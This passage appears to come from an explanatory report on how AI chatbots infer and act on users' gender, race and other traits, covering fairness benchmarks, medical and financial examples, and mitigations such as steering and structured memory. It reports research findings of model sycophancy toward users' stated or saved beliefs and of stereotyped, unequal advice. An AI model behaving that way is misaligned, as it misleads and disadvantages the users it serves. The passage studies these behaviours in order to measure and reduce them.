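Fairness tests can reward this kind of mistake. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 favored models that ignore differences between groups. They then compiled 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which require the model to tell two groups apart. For example, a US store that bans headwear can refuse to let an employee wear a baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab. In the other half, the model should treat the groups alike. There are two scores:

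difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that require one

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + unwarranted distinctions)

Suppose a model picks the right group on 600 of 1,000 questions that require a distinction, and wrongly picks a group on 200 of 1,000 that don't. It scores 600/1,000 = 0.6 for difference awareness and 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75 for contextual awareness.

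GPT-4o scored at least 0.97 on older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on tests of difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their difference awareness. After that instruction, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. The models tested date from 2024, and the questions leave out medicine and mostly concern people described to the model rather than the user. Some of the "correct" answers are also political judgments, such as which groups should benefit from affirmative action.

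Newer models may recognize relevant differences between groups but default to equal treatment. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether group membership should matter before they answered. This method gave the highest difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But the score doesn't penalize unwarranted distinctions, and telling a model the correct first decision didn't always improve its final answer.

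The evidence for considering a user's circumstances is stronger. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions about health and money. Another model rated the answers about 5 out of 7 for safety when it had no information about the user, and rated the same answers about 3 when it was told that the user was highly vulnerable, for example because of debt, illness and isolation. The researchers didn't check these ratings against a large set of human ones, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The result supports using facts such as debt and illness more than using race or gender.

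### The case against acting on a guess

A chatbot's guess about a user may be wrong, as Kimi K2.6's guesses about the gender of PRISM's participants often were. The user may also have left the information out on purpose. A woman who asks what salary to request might not mention her gender because she wants the figure a man would get.

Even a correct guess gives little information about one person, because people within a group differ so much. Knowing someone's true group can also make a prediction worse. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained a simple statistical model to screen for sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. They compared its errors with and without information about sex and age group.

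| Group | People | Error without sex and age | Error with sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

The extra information reduced errors overall but increased them for young men and older women. One reason this can happen is that a simple model adds one adjustment for sex and another for age, and their sum may not fit older women. The increases were small, roughly one extra mistake among the young men and three among the older women, but the same pattern appeared in new data.

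Under a proposed "fair use" rule for prediction models that use group information, each group must get predictions at least as accurate as it would without that information, and at least as accurate as it would get by claiming to belong to another group. Otherwise, some people would do better to hide or misstate who they are. A chatbot is far more flexible than these models, but using identity to improve its answers on average could also make them worse for some users.

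### A sleeping pill and a kidney test

In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration halved the recommended dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem for women, from 10 mg to 5 mg for the immediate-release version, because women clear the drug more slowly. According to the FDA's *Risk of next-morning impairment after use of insomnia drugs* (2013), about 15% of women and 3% of men still had enough in their blood to impair driving eight hours after a 10 mg dose. A chatbot that told everyone to take 10 mg would put more women than men at risk.

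The case for a lower zolpidem dose for women is not clear-cut, since 85% of the women were below that level. The FDA also told manufacturers to recommend that doctors consider the lower dose for men. Some researchers argue that there is no firm clinical evidence for a separate women's dose, and South Korea had not adopted one by 2023, according to *Gender differences in spontaneous adverse event reports associated with zolpidem*. Few drug labels recommend different doses for women and men, according to *Effect of CYP3A4 metabolism on sex differences in the pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics*.

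Kidney medicine kept sex in its standard equation but removed race. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives the 2021 version. For creatinine levels above *κ*, which is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, it simplifies to

kidney function = 142 × (creatinine / *κ*)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

For the two 60-year-olds with a creatinine level of 1.2, this gives about 69 for the man and 52 for the woman.

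Earlier equations also had a term for race, because Black participants in the original studies had higher creatinine on average at the same level of kidney function. The term raised Black patients' results by 15.9% or 21.2%, depending on the equation, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*. This could delay a transplant, because patients in the US can start to build up waiting time for a kidney once their estimated function falls to 20. With the 15.9% adjustment, a Black patient whose result would otherwise be 18 came out at 20.9 and did not yet qualify.

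*National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology Release New Way* (2021) recommended the kidney function equation without race. From January 2023, hospitals also had to backdate the waiting times of Black patients whom the old calculation had disadvantaged, according to HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. By June 2025, 21,119 people had been credited with a median of 1.7 more years of waiting time, according to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants*. Mass General Brigham's *National policy associated with increased kidney transplants for Black patients* reports that the study linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates.

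Removing race made estimates of kidney function less accurate. The new equation slightly underestimates it in Black people and overestimates it in others, according to *CYSTATIN C*. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes one study that found modest bias without race and another that found a larger bias and poorer accuracy. Both studies suggested measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood, because estimates based on it don't need an adjustment for race. A doctor or a chatbot has less reason to rely on a group average when a better measurement is available.

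### Living longer and disliking risk

Women's longer lives can matter for retirement planning. According to the National Center for Health Statistics, American women aged 65 in 2023 could expect to live another 20.7 years, and men another 18.2. Suppose a retired man has $500,000 that just keeps up with inflation. If he plans for 25 years, he can spend $20,000 a year. A woman with the same savings who plans for 27.5 years can spend about $18,200 a year, or 9% less. A chatbot that gave her the man's budget would raise her risk of running out of money.

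But women's average life expectancy is a poor guide to how long one woman will live. A woman with serious heart disease may need to plan for fewer years than a healthy man whose parents lived to 100. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer couldn't make women pay more than men into a pension fund on the grounds that women live longer on average. The difference in averages was real, but many of the women who paid more would not live as long as the average man.

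Assuming that a woman dislikes risk is harder to defend, because willingness to take risks is a preference the chatbot can ask about. Her longer life expectancy may also mean that her savings need to last longer, which is, if anything, a reason to keep more of them in investments that can grow. Assuming she dislikes risk could push the advice the other way, and the experiments found that chatbots recommended slightly less stock to women.

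### Help with English

Suppose a ninth-grader who recently moved from Colombia asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis in Spanish. She chose the language, and a good answer can contain all the science a classmate would get in English. If she also asks for help with the grammar in an English essay, the chatbot can correct it and still comment on her argument. The feedback models in *Marked Pedagogies* wrote less about evidence and reasoning when a label identified the student as an English learner.

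Now suppose a student named Juan asks the same question in English and gets a simpler answer, or one in Spanish. He may speak only English, and a chatbot can't tell from his name how much biology he knows. The models that Weissburg and colleagues tested often answered in Spanish when a label described the student as Hispanic.

### Jin and colleagues' moral questions

Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, argue that developers should judge implicit personalization case by case. They suggest questions based on three traditions in moral philosophy:

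- **Consequentialism**, which judges actions by their results: does the tailored answer do more good than the general one, for whom, and over what period?
- **Deontology**, which judges actions by duties and rules: does using the person's background violate a law or regulation, such as one on privacy or discrimination?
- **Contractualism**, which looks for principles people could agree on: would people accept this use after public discussion, and do users know about it and consent?

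Under this framework, a model can go wrong by personalizing when it shouldn't or by failing to personalize when it should. A benign example from the paper is the question "What color is a football?" An American who writes "color" probably means the brown ball, while a Briton who writes "colour" probably means the black and white one. All seven models tested adapted to American or British spelling in questions like this.

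Their example of harmful personalization is an essay that gets worse because the request is in African American English or a learner's English. They report such a difference in quality for only one model, Alpaca, but their published figures show at least one significant difference between styles for six of the seven models, even after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-4's essays scored slightly higher for requests in African American English, while two Vicuna models' essays scored lower.

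In a third example, a user states a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and then asks about something else. GPT-4's accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower than for users who had stated a true belief. Jin and colleagues suggest that such answers may please the user now but harm society later, so the framework's moral questions can have conflicting answers. The framework has no method for weighing them against each other. It also applies to a whole kind of use, so it doesn't determine what a chatbot should do when it is only fairly sure about one user.

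### A four-part test

The examples from medicine, finance and education suggest four questions that a chatbot could apply to a single answer:

1. Is the attribute relevant to this question?
2. Did the user state it?
3. Does using it help this user?
4. Does the answer disclose that it used the attribute?

If a user says she is a woman and asks about zolpidem, a chatbot can pass all four tests by recommending that she discuss a 5 mg dose with her doctor and explaining that women clear the drug more slowly. A chatbot that gives a student easier algebra because her name is Lakisha, without mentioning the reason, fails all four. It isn't enough for a patient to state their race, as the old kidney equation shows. Its race adjustment could delay a transplant even if the patient knew about it, and the adjustment's relevance was in dispute.

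When a chatbot discloses its assumptions about a user, the user can correct them. A woman with a serious illness can object if a chatbot tells her, "I've planned for a long retirement because women live longer on average," but she may not know to object if it only gives her a lower spending figure.

A strict version of the test would rule out some harmless guesses. The American who asks about a football never stated a nationality, but little goes wrong if the chatbot assumes one. Whether a guess is acceptable therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The informal tests of newer models roughly fit this standard, since they suggested that style affected book and travel recommendations more than advice about pay or health.

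### What a wrong guess costs

A chatbot that guesses users' identities with 80% accuracy tailors its answers wrongly for 200 of every 1,000 users. We can choose between guessing, asking and giving everyone a general answer by comparing the value of each option. Let *p* be the accuracy of the guess, *B* the benefit of correct tailoring over a general answer, *C* the harm of wrong tailoring, and *q* the burden of asking.

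value of guessing = *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

value of asking = *B* − *q*

Both are relative to the general answer, which has a value of zero. The formula for asking assumes that users answer truthfully.

Suppose a chatbot guesses a user's identity correctly 80% of the time, and correct tailoring is worth 1 point more than the general answer. With a drug dose, wrong tailoring might lose 5 points, so guessing is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, which is worse than giving everyone the general answer. Asking is the best choice as long as the inconvenience of the question is less than 1 point. With a book recommendation, wrong tailoring might lose only half a point, so guessing is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Asking is better only if the inconvenience is less than 0.3 points, and many users would rather just see some books.

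If 500 of the 1,000 users were women and the chatbot recommended 10 mg of zolpidem to everyone it took for a man, it would give that advice to 100 women. The FDA's figures suggest that if they followed it, about 15 would still have enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. The chatbot could have prevented the mistake by asking users their sex.

The 200 errors would also fall mostly on the people who fit stereotypes least. A chatbot may guess wrong in conversation after conversation about a man who likes clothing design, but hardly ever about a man who likes beer and football.

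### When asking causes problems

Questions about sex, race or income can feel intrusive, particularly if the user only wants a recipe and can't see why they matter. Some users will stop using the chatbot or give false answers.

Asking for a user's gender may also change the answer in ways the user didn't want, because it replaces a weak cue, such as a name, with a much stronger one. In Weeber and colleagues' audit, explicit statements of identity led to differences between groups far more often than names did.

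Identity details that a user gives for one question can also affect later answers. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that after six more rounds of neutral conversation, all three models they tested still rated the user's stated social class as the most likely option at least 99% of the time. A woman who mentions her sex when asking about medicine might therefore get different salary advice later in the same conversation.

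Saved memories could carry the effect into other chats. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, discussed abortion, vaccination and other political topics with ChatGPT until it saved the views of two invented users. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. The answers tended to match each user's apparent politics, with more about the economy for one and more about democracy for the other. This was a small study of political views, but it shows why a fact a user gives for one purpose shouldn't automatically affect answers on other subjects.

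A chatbot can often avoid asking about identity by giving both answers: "The usual starting dose is 5 mg for women and 5 or 10 mg for men." Google Translate does something similar with a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify gender, offering both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". If the chatbot does need to ask, it can ask about the fact that affects the answer. When a drug could harm a fetus, "Could you be pregnant?" is more useful than "Are you a woman?" When someone wants to invest, the chatbot learns more by asking "How would you feel if your savings fell by a third?" than by asking about gender.

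The user may also have already given the relevant fact. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rates real ChatGPT answers against health-related details from each user's earlier conversations. A chatbot with memory could use such details without asking again, if the user has agreed to that.

Asking the user a few questions won't make advice safe for everyone. When Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each request, the answers still scored lower for safety when the judge knew the user's full circumstances. Sometimes there is no time to ask. A chatbot should tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance before asking anything about who they are.

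## Ways to reduce stereotyped answers

Developers can change a chatbot's instructions, its internal activations, the memories it receives or the user's message. They can also let users correct the chatbot's guesses. Researchers have tested all of these remedies, mostly on small or old models. However, they often measured whether the model's guess changed rather than whether users got better advice.

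### Telling the model not to guess

In a second version of their DAIQ audit, Panda and colleagues again asked models to work out who had written a neutral question. This time, they told the models not to rely on stereotypes or vague language, and to answer "Unknown" if the question contained no clear clues. Stated guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, even from models such as GPT-4.1 mini and Grok-4 that had guessed nearly every time before. Some guesses about education remained, usually that the user was highly educated, and Claude 3.5 Haiku kept guessing income and location more often than the other models.

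The new rule both allowed the models to abstain and warned them against stereotypes, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. In an ordinary conversation nobody asks for a guess, so only the warning could help.

The test also counts only what a model writes about the user. A model can decline to name a user's race and still base its answer on a guess, as Llama did when it wrote a user a story about Korean street food. Panda and colleagues had earlier found signs that neutral answers leaned toward the guessed gender, but they didn't report repeating that comparison with the new rule. To find out whether the rule makes advice fairer, researchers would have to ask for advice under different names, with and without the rule, and see whether the advice differs less between names when the rule is used.

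Instructions have had mixed effects on actual decisions. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated its racial gap in loan approvals but not in interest rates. When Singh and colleagues told models to ignore how patients described their illness, the accuracy gap between the clinician's and the patients' versions shrank by 14%, mostly because accuracy fell by 1.3 points on the clinician's version, which the models had handled best. Accuracy on the patients' versions rose by only 0.1 points.

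### Steering the model toward what the user said

With access to a model's activations, researchers can change its guess directly. Neplenbroek and colleagues added a multiple of a linear probe's weights for the group the user had stated:

*h*′ = *h* + *N* × *w*_stated

Here *h* is the model's activations and *N* is the strength of the push. In the earlier two-number example, activations of 3 and 1 gave a 98% probability of "female", and the weights for "male" were −1 and 1. If the user has said he is a man, adding the "male" weights once changes the activations to 2 and 2, which gives each gender a 50% probability. Adding them twice gives 1 and 3, and the probability of "male" rises to 98%. Adding them ten times gives −7 and 11, which may be unlike any activations the model normally produces.

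The researchers tested steering on conversations in which users stated their identity and then discussed topics stereotypically linked to another group. With steering, the stated group was the model's most likely option at the end of more than 77% of conversations, and at the end of all conversations for many groups. The models also mentioned the stated group more often in their answers. When the steering was too strong, the answers consisted only of the group's name.

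Making a chatbot use the identity a user stated, instead of its own guess, helps a man who keeps getting suggestions for dresses. But it may not help a woman who asks what salary to request, because it makes her gender more prominent in an answer where it shouldn't matter.

For users who hadn't stated a group, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the models toward "no information" instead. This made the stereotyped group less likely for some attributes, but the models then mentioned that group even more often when users made indirect requests, such as asking for a story about their culture. One possible reason is that the probe learned "no information" from openings like "Hello, I want to ask you some questions," so its weights may represent a plain greeting better than they represent the absence of a guess.

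Steering requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models. A company that steered its own model would need to check for side effects, since steering toward one attribute can change many other things. For example, steering Llama toward "educated" made it abandon correct answers. The company could compare the steered and unsteered models on unrelated math, medical and safety questions and, as a control, steer the model by the same amount in a random direction.

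### Letting users see and correct the guess

Chen and colleagues' dashboard, TalkTuner, appears next to the chat. It lists the user's apparent age, gender, education and social class, each with a confidence from 0 to 100%. All four start as "unknown". A user can set an attribute, for example gender to 100% male, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

The display and the controls use different probes. The display's probe was slightly better at reading gender but worse at steering answers. When it was used for steering, GPT-4 matched the answers to the intended gender on 24 of 30 questions, compared with 28 for the controls' probe.

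The 19 participants used the system to choose an outfit, plan a trip and design an exercise program. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated how much they wanted to see the chatbot's assumptions at 6.1 and how much they wanted to use the controls at 6.0. Nearly half found answers they considered biased. When one man planning a 10-day trip to the Maldives set his social class to low, the chatbot cut the trip to 8 days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. A woman who also got better answers that way said it made her sad that the best settings didn't match who she was.

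The dashboard also has drawbacks. Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy. One pointed out that a poor user might not like having to select "low". Users whom the chatbot most often guesses wrong about would also have to make the most corrections.

Ten of the 19 participants said they trusted the chatbot more when its guesses about them were accurate. That trust could be misplaced, since a chatbot can guess a woman's gender correctly and still suggest too low a salary. The dashboard was also sometimes wrong. Nine participants had doctorates, and most participants worked or studied in science or technology, so other users might find the dashboard harder to interpret.

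### Keeping saved memories apart

A chatbot typically receives all of a user's saved memories as one list, whatever the user has asked. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tested whether sorting the list would help. Another model sorted the memories under headings such as "Health", "Finance" and "Employment", and the chatbot received them all under those headings. One version had eleven fixed headings, and another let the sorting model add its own, such as "Family".

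The researchers tested seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In 200 test requests, a memory from an unrelated part of the user's life could wrongly affect the answer. In another 100, the chatbot needed a memory to answer well. The table gives average failure rates.

| What the chatbot received | Used an irrelevant memory | Failed to use a helpful one |
|---|---|---|
| One unsorted list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
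| Fixed headings | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| Headings the sorting model could add to | 47.4% | 20.7% |
| Only memories similar to the request | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Flexible headings reduced the use of irrelevant memories in every model, by 8.8 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V3.2 improved most, from 69% to 55%. The change is simple and loses no information, but the models still used irrelevant memories in almost half of the test requests. Showing the chatbot only the memories most similar to the request reduced the use of irrelevant memories much more, but the chatbot then usually lacked the memory it needed.

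Headings hardly affected sycophancy. When a saved belief could push the model to agree with the user, the model failed about 95% of the time with headings and 96.5% without them.

Hannoon and colleagues didn't test stereotypes about gender or race. One of their fixed headings is "Identity", and a chatbot answering a salary question would still receive whatever is under it. Some memories belong under more than one heading. A pregnancy, for example, is a health matter that is relevant to a question about parental leave but not to one about what salary to request. The researchers found that sorting worked less well for memories like this. Their tests averaged at most about 16 memories per request, while a regular user may accumulate hundreds.

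### Removing names and rewriting messages

A chatbot company could replace the user's name with a placeholder before the model reads the message, then restore the name in the finished letter or form. This would stop the name from affecting the answer, but dialect, earlier conversations and saved facts could still affect it. In Tonneau and colleagues' audit, names usually produced small gaps, so removing them might change little.

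Removing everything that suggests a user's gender is riskier. A woman asking about zolpidem needs the chatbot to know her sex. Removing the patient's gender also changed the models' advice in *The Medium is the Message*.

Rewriting the message in a neutral style can remove hints about the user from the wording as well as from names. Singh and colleagues had each model turn a patient's story into a short clinical note, then answer from the note without seeing the story. The note had to keep the patient's age, sex, symptoms, dates, medicines and home remedies. It had to leave out money worries, family pressure, emotion and metaphor, and add nothing. The table shows averages for the 11 models that could follow these steps.

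| Method | Accuracy, clinician's version | Accuracy, patients' versions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 points |
| Reason step by step and ignore the patient's style | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 points |
| Write a clinical note first | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 points |
| Fill in a fixed form first | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 points |

Writing a note halved the gap, mainly by improving the answers to patients. Part of the gain came because the models also received the original exam question after writing the note, and many of the patients' versions had reworded that question. The gap still fell by 3.3 points in the 207 cases where both patient versions already contained the original question. The fixed form narrowed the gap about as much, but it lost so much information that the models did worse on every version.

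Another model judged that the notes preserved only 81% to 84% of the facts in the patients' stories. About a third of the notes stated a numerical age that the patient hadn't given, and half of these ages were off by eight years or more. Between 19% and 29% included an invented vital sign, test result or dose. Each medically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point.

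Even a note that followed the instructions could leave out something important. A patient who mentions money trouble may be skipping insulin to save money, and despair can be a symptom of depression. The note could also overstate a patient's certainty by recording "swollen calf" when she wrote that her calf was "maybe a bit swollen".

Unlike an exam, a chatbot can show the user the note and ask whether it is right. Software could also flag any number in the note that doesn't appear in the original message. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the patient's own words visible to the clinician. When someone uses the chatbot at home, it could check its advice against both the original message and the note.

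### Adding search and expert cases

Xing and Gouliev tried to reduce racial bias in diagnosis by dividing the task into steps. Each test case stated the patient's race. DeepSeek V3 first searched the web and drafted a list of possible diagnoses. It then consulted a collection of real cases with diagnoses ranked by experts, and wrote a final list. Its instructions gave the expert cases a weight of 90% and the web search 10%.

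| Measure | DeepSeek V3 alone | With the added steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in rank between racial groups | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Average p-value | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Median p-value | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Share of comparisons with p < 0.05 | 0% | 1.67% |

The smaller difference in rank is the most useful result here. It means the model placed the most important diagnoses at more similar positions whatever the patient's race. The p-values add little, since a high p-value doesn't show that two groups are treated alike. The result in the last row got worse, but 1.67% is one significant result in 60 comparisons, which chance could easily produce.

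DeepSeek V3 had no significant racial differences to begin with, so there was little bias to remove. Grok 3, which had eight, would have been a harder test. If the collection of expert cases included the ten test cases, the model could also have looked up the experts' answers, which it couldn't do for a real patient. The researchers didn't check whether the diagnoses were equally accurate for each race, so the lists could have become more similar across races without becoming more accurate.

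Extra steps can also make answers worse. When Singh and colleagues added a reasoning step and medical tools to the fixed-form method, overall accuracy fell to 50.8%, compared with 57.9% for answering directly.

### What developers train for and report

Training can reduce stereotypes before a model reaches users. The final stage of training did this in the OpenAI models that Eloundou and colleagues compared. But training for one goal can widen other gaps between groups, as it did in the tutoring model TutorRL, so developers need to retest the model for every group afterwards.

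In 2026 OpenAI continued to report results from a fairness test that compares answers to users with men's and women's names. The scores below are from its GPT-5.5 report, and lower is better.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.0100 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 |

OpenAI divided these scores by ten, so GPT-5.5's raw score is about 11%. If that is a simple share of roughly 600 requests, sampling error alone could move it by about 2.5 percentage points either way, or 0.0025 after the division. The rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is 0.0024, so a real increase of about a quarter could look the same as chance.

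Dividing by ten also only roughly corrects for the test's difficult requests. If the adjusted score is a rate, 0.0112 means about 1.1% of ordinary requests, over ten times the rate Eloundou and colleagues found in a random sample. The two measures may not count the same thing, so the difference doesn't show that stereotypes have become more common.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also includes the first-person fairness evaluation. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the original name test covered mainly English conversations, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups.

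Improving the average quality of answers is different from reducing stereotyped ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of health answers for clinicians, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better answers overall should help most users, but an average can rise while one group gains much less than another.

OpenAI also wants its models to act on some guesses about users. It trained GPT-6 Astra to follow stricter rules on subjects such as eating disorders and sexual content when a user is "known or predicted to be under 18". Protecting teenagers is a good reason to use age, but a wrong prediction would restrict the answers an adult gets or apply the adult rules to a teenager. A ban on all guesses about users would rule out this protection, so developers need to specify which guesses a model may use and for what.

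### A test to run before release

A better release test would start with about 300 real requests about health, money and schoolwork, used with permission. It should include borderline cases, because advice about an obvious emergency will rarely change with the chatbot's guess about the user's gender or race. It should also include some questions whose answers should depend on the user's sex, such as the dose of zolpidem, so that a model can't pass by ignoring everything about the user.

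Testers would send each request with several kinds of cue:

| Cue | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Several names for each group | The request and all other memories |
| Dialect | Grammar and vocabulary, checked by native speakers | Symptoms, amounts and other facts |
| Earlier conversation | Real chats from many users in each group | Topic, length and the final request |
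| Saved memory | A fact that suggests a group, such as joining a women's running club | The request |
| Explicit label | "I'm a Black woman" or another group | The request |

Testers should audit the chatbot as the public will use it, with its real instructions, memory system, search tools and randomness setting. Testing the model alone could miss a problem that begins when the chatbot saves a memory. Testers should repeat the audit after any major change to these parts, even if the model stays the same.

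The chatbot should answer in its own words, and graders should score each answer with a checklist written for that request. For a sore calf after a long flight, the checklist might include mentioning a blood clot, recommending care that day and explaining when to call an ambulance. Testers should hide the user's name and background from graders, including any mention of them in the answers. Doctors, financial advisers and teachers should check a sample of the grades in their own fields.

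To get a re-run baseline, testers would send every version ten times, along with some harmless paraphrases. If *m* is the number of requests, *r* the number of answers per request for each group, *v* the average variance of a yes-or-no item on the checklist and *s* how much the true gap varies between requests, the standard error of the average gap is

√[(2*v*/*r* + *s*²) / *m*]

Suppose testers use versions for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compare the 20 answers for Black users with the 20 for white users. With 300 requests, *v* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.05, the standard error is about 0.65 percentage points, so a 90% confidence interval would extend about 1.1 points either way. If there were no real gap, the test would have about an 85% chance of ruling out a gap as large as 2 points.

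With five cues, four versions and ten runs, this takes 60,000 answers, plus those for the paraphrases. That is far fewer than in Tonneau and colleagues' audit, so a large developer could easily afford it. Grading that many long answers would cost more than generating them, and models would have to do most of the grading.

Before seeing any answers, the company should publish the largest gap it would accept for each kind of harm. A two-point gap might be acceptable for book recommendations but not for advice to go to an emergency room. The company should report results separately for each cue, since an average over all five could hide a large gap for dialect. It should also publish each group's scores, because a model could narrow the gap by giving everyone worse advice.

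Answers could favor different groups on different requests, so testers should rerun the requests with the largest differences. They could also add a small artificial gap, for example by deleting a warning from 3% of one group's answers, to check that the graders and statistical tests can detect it.
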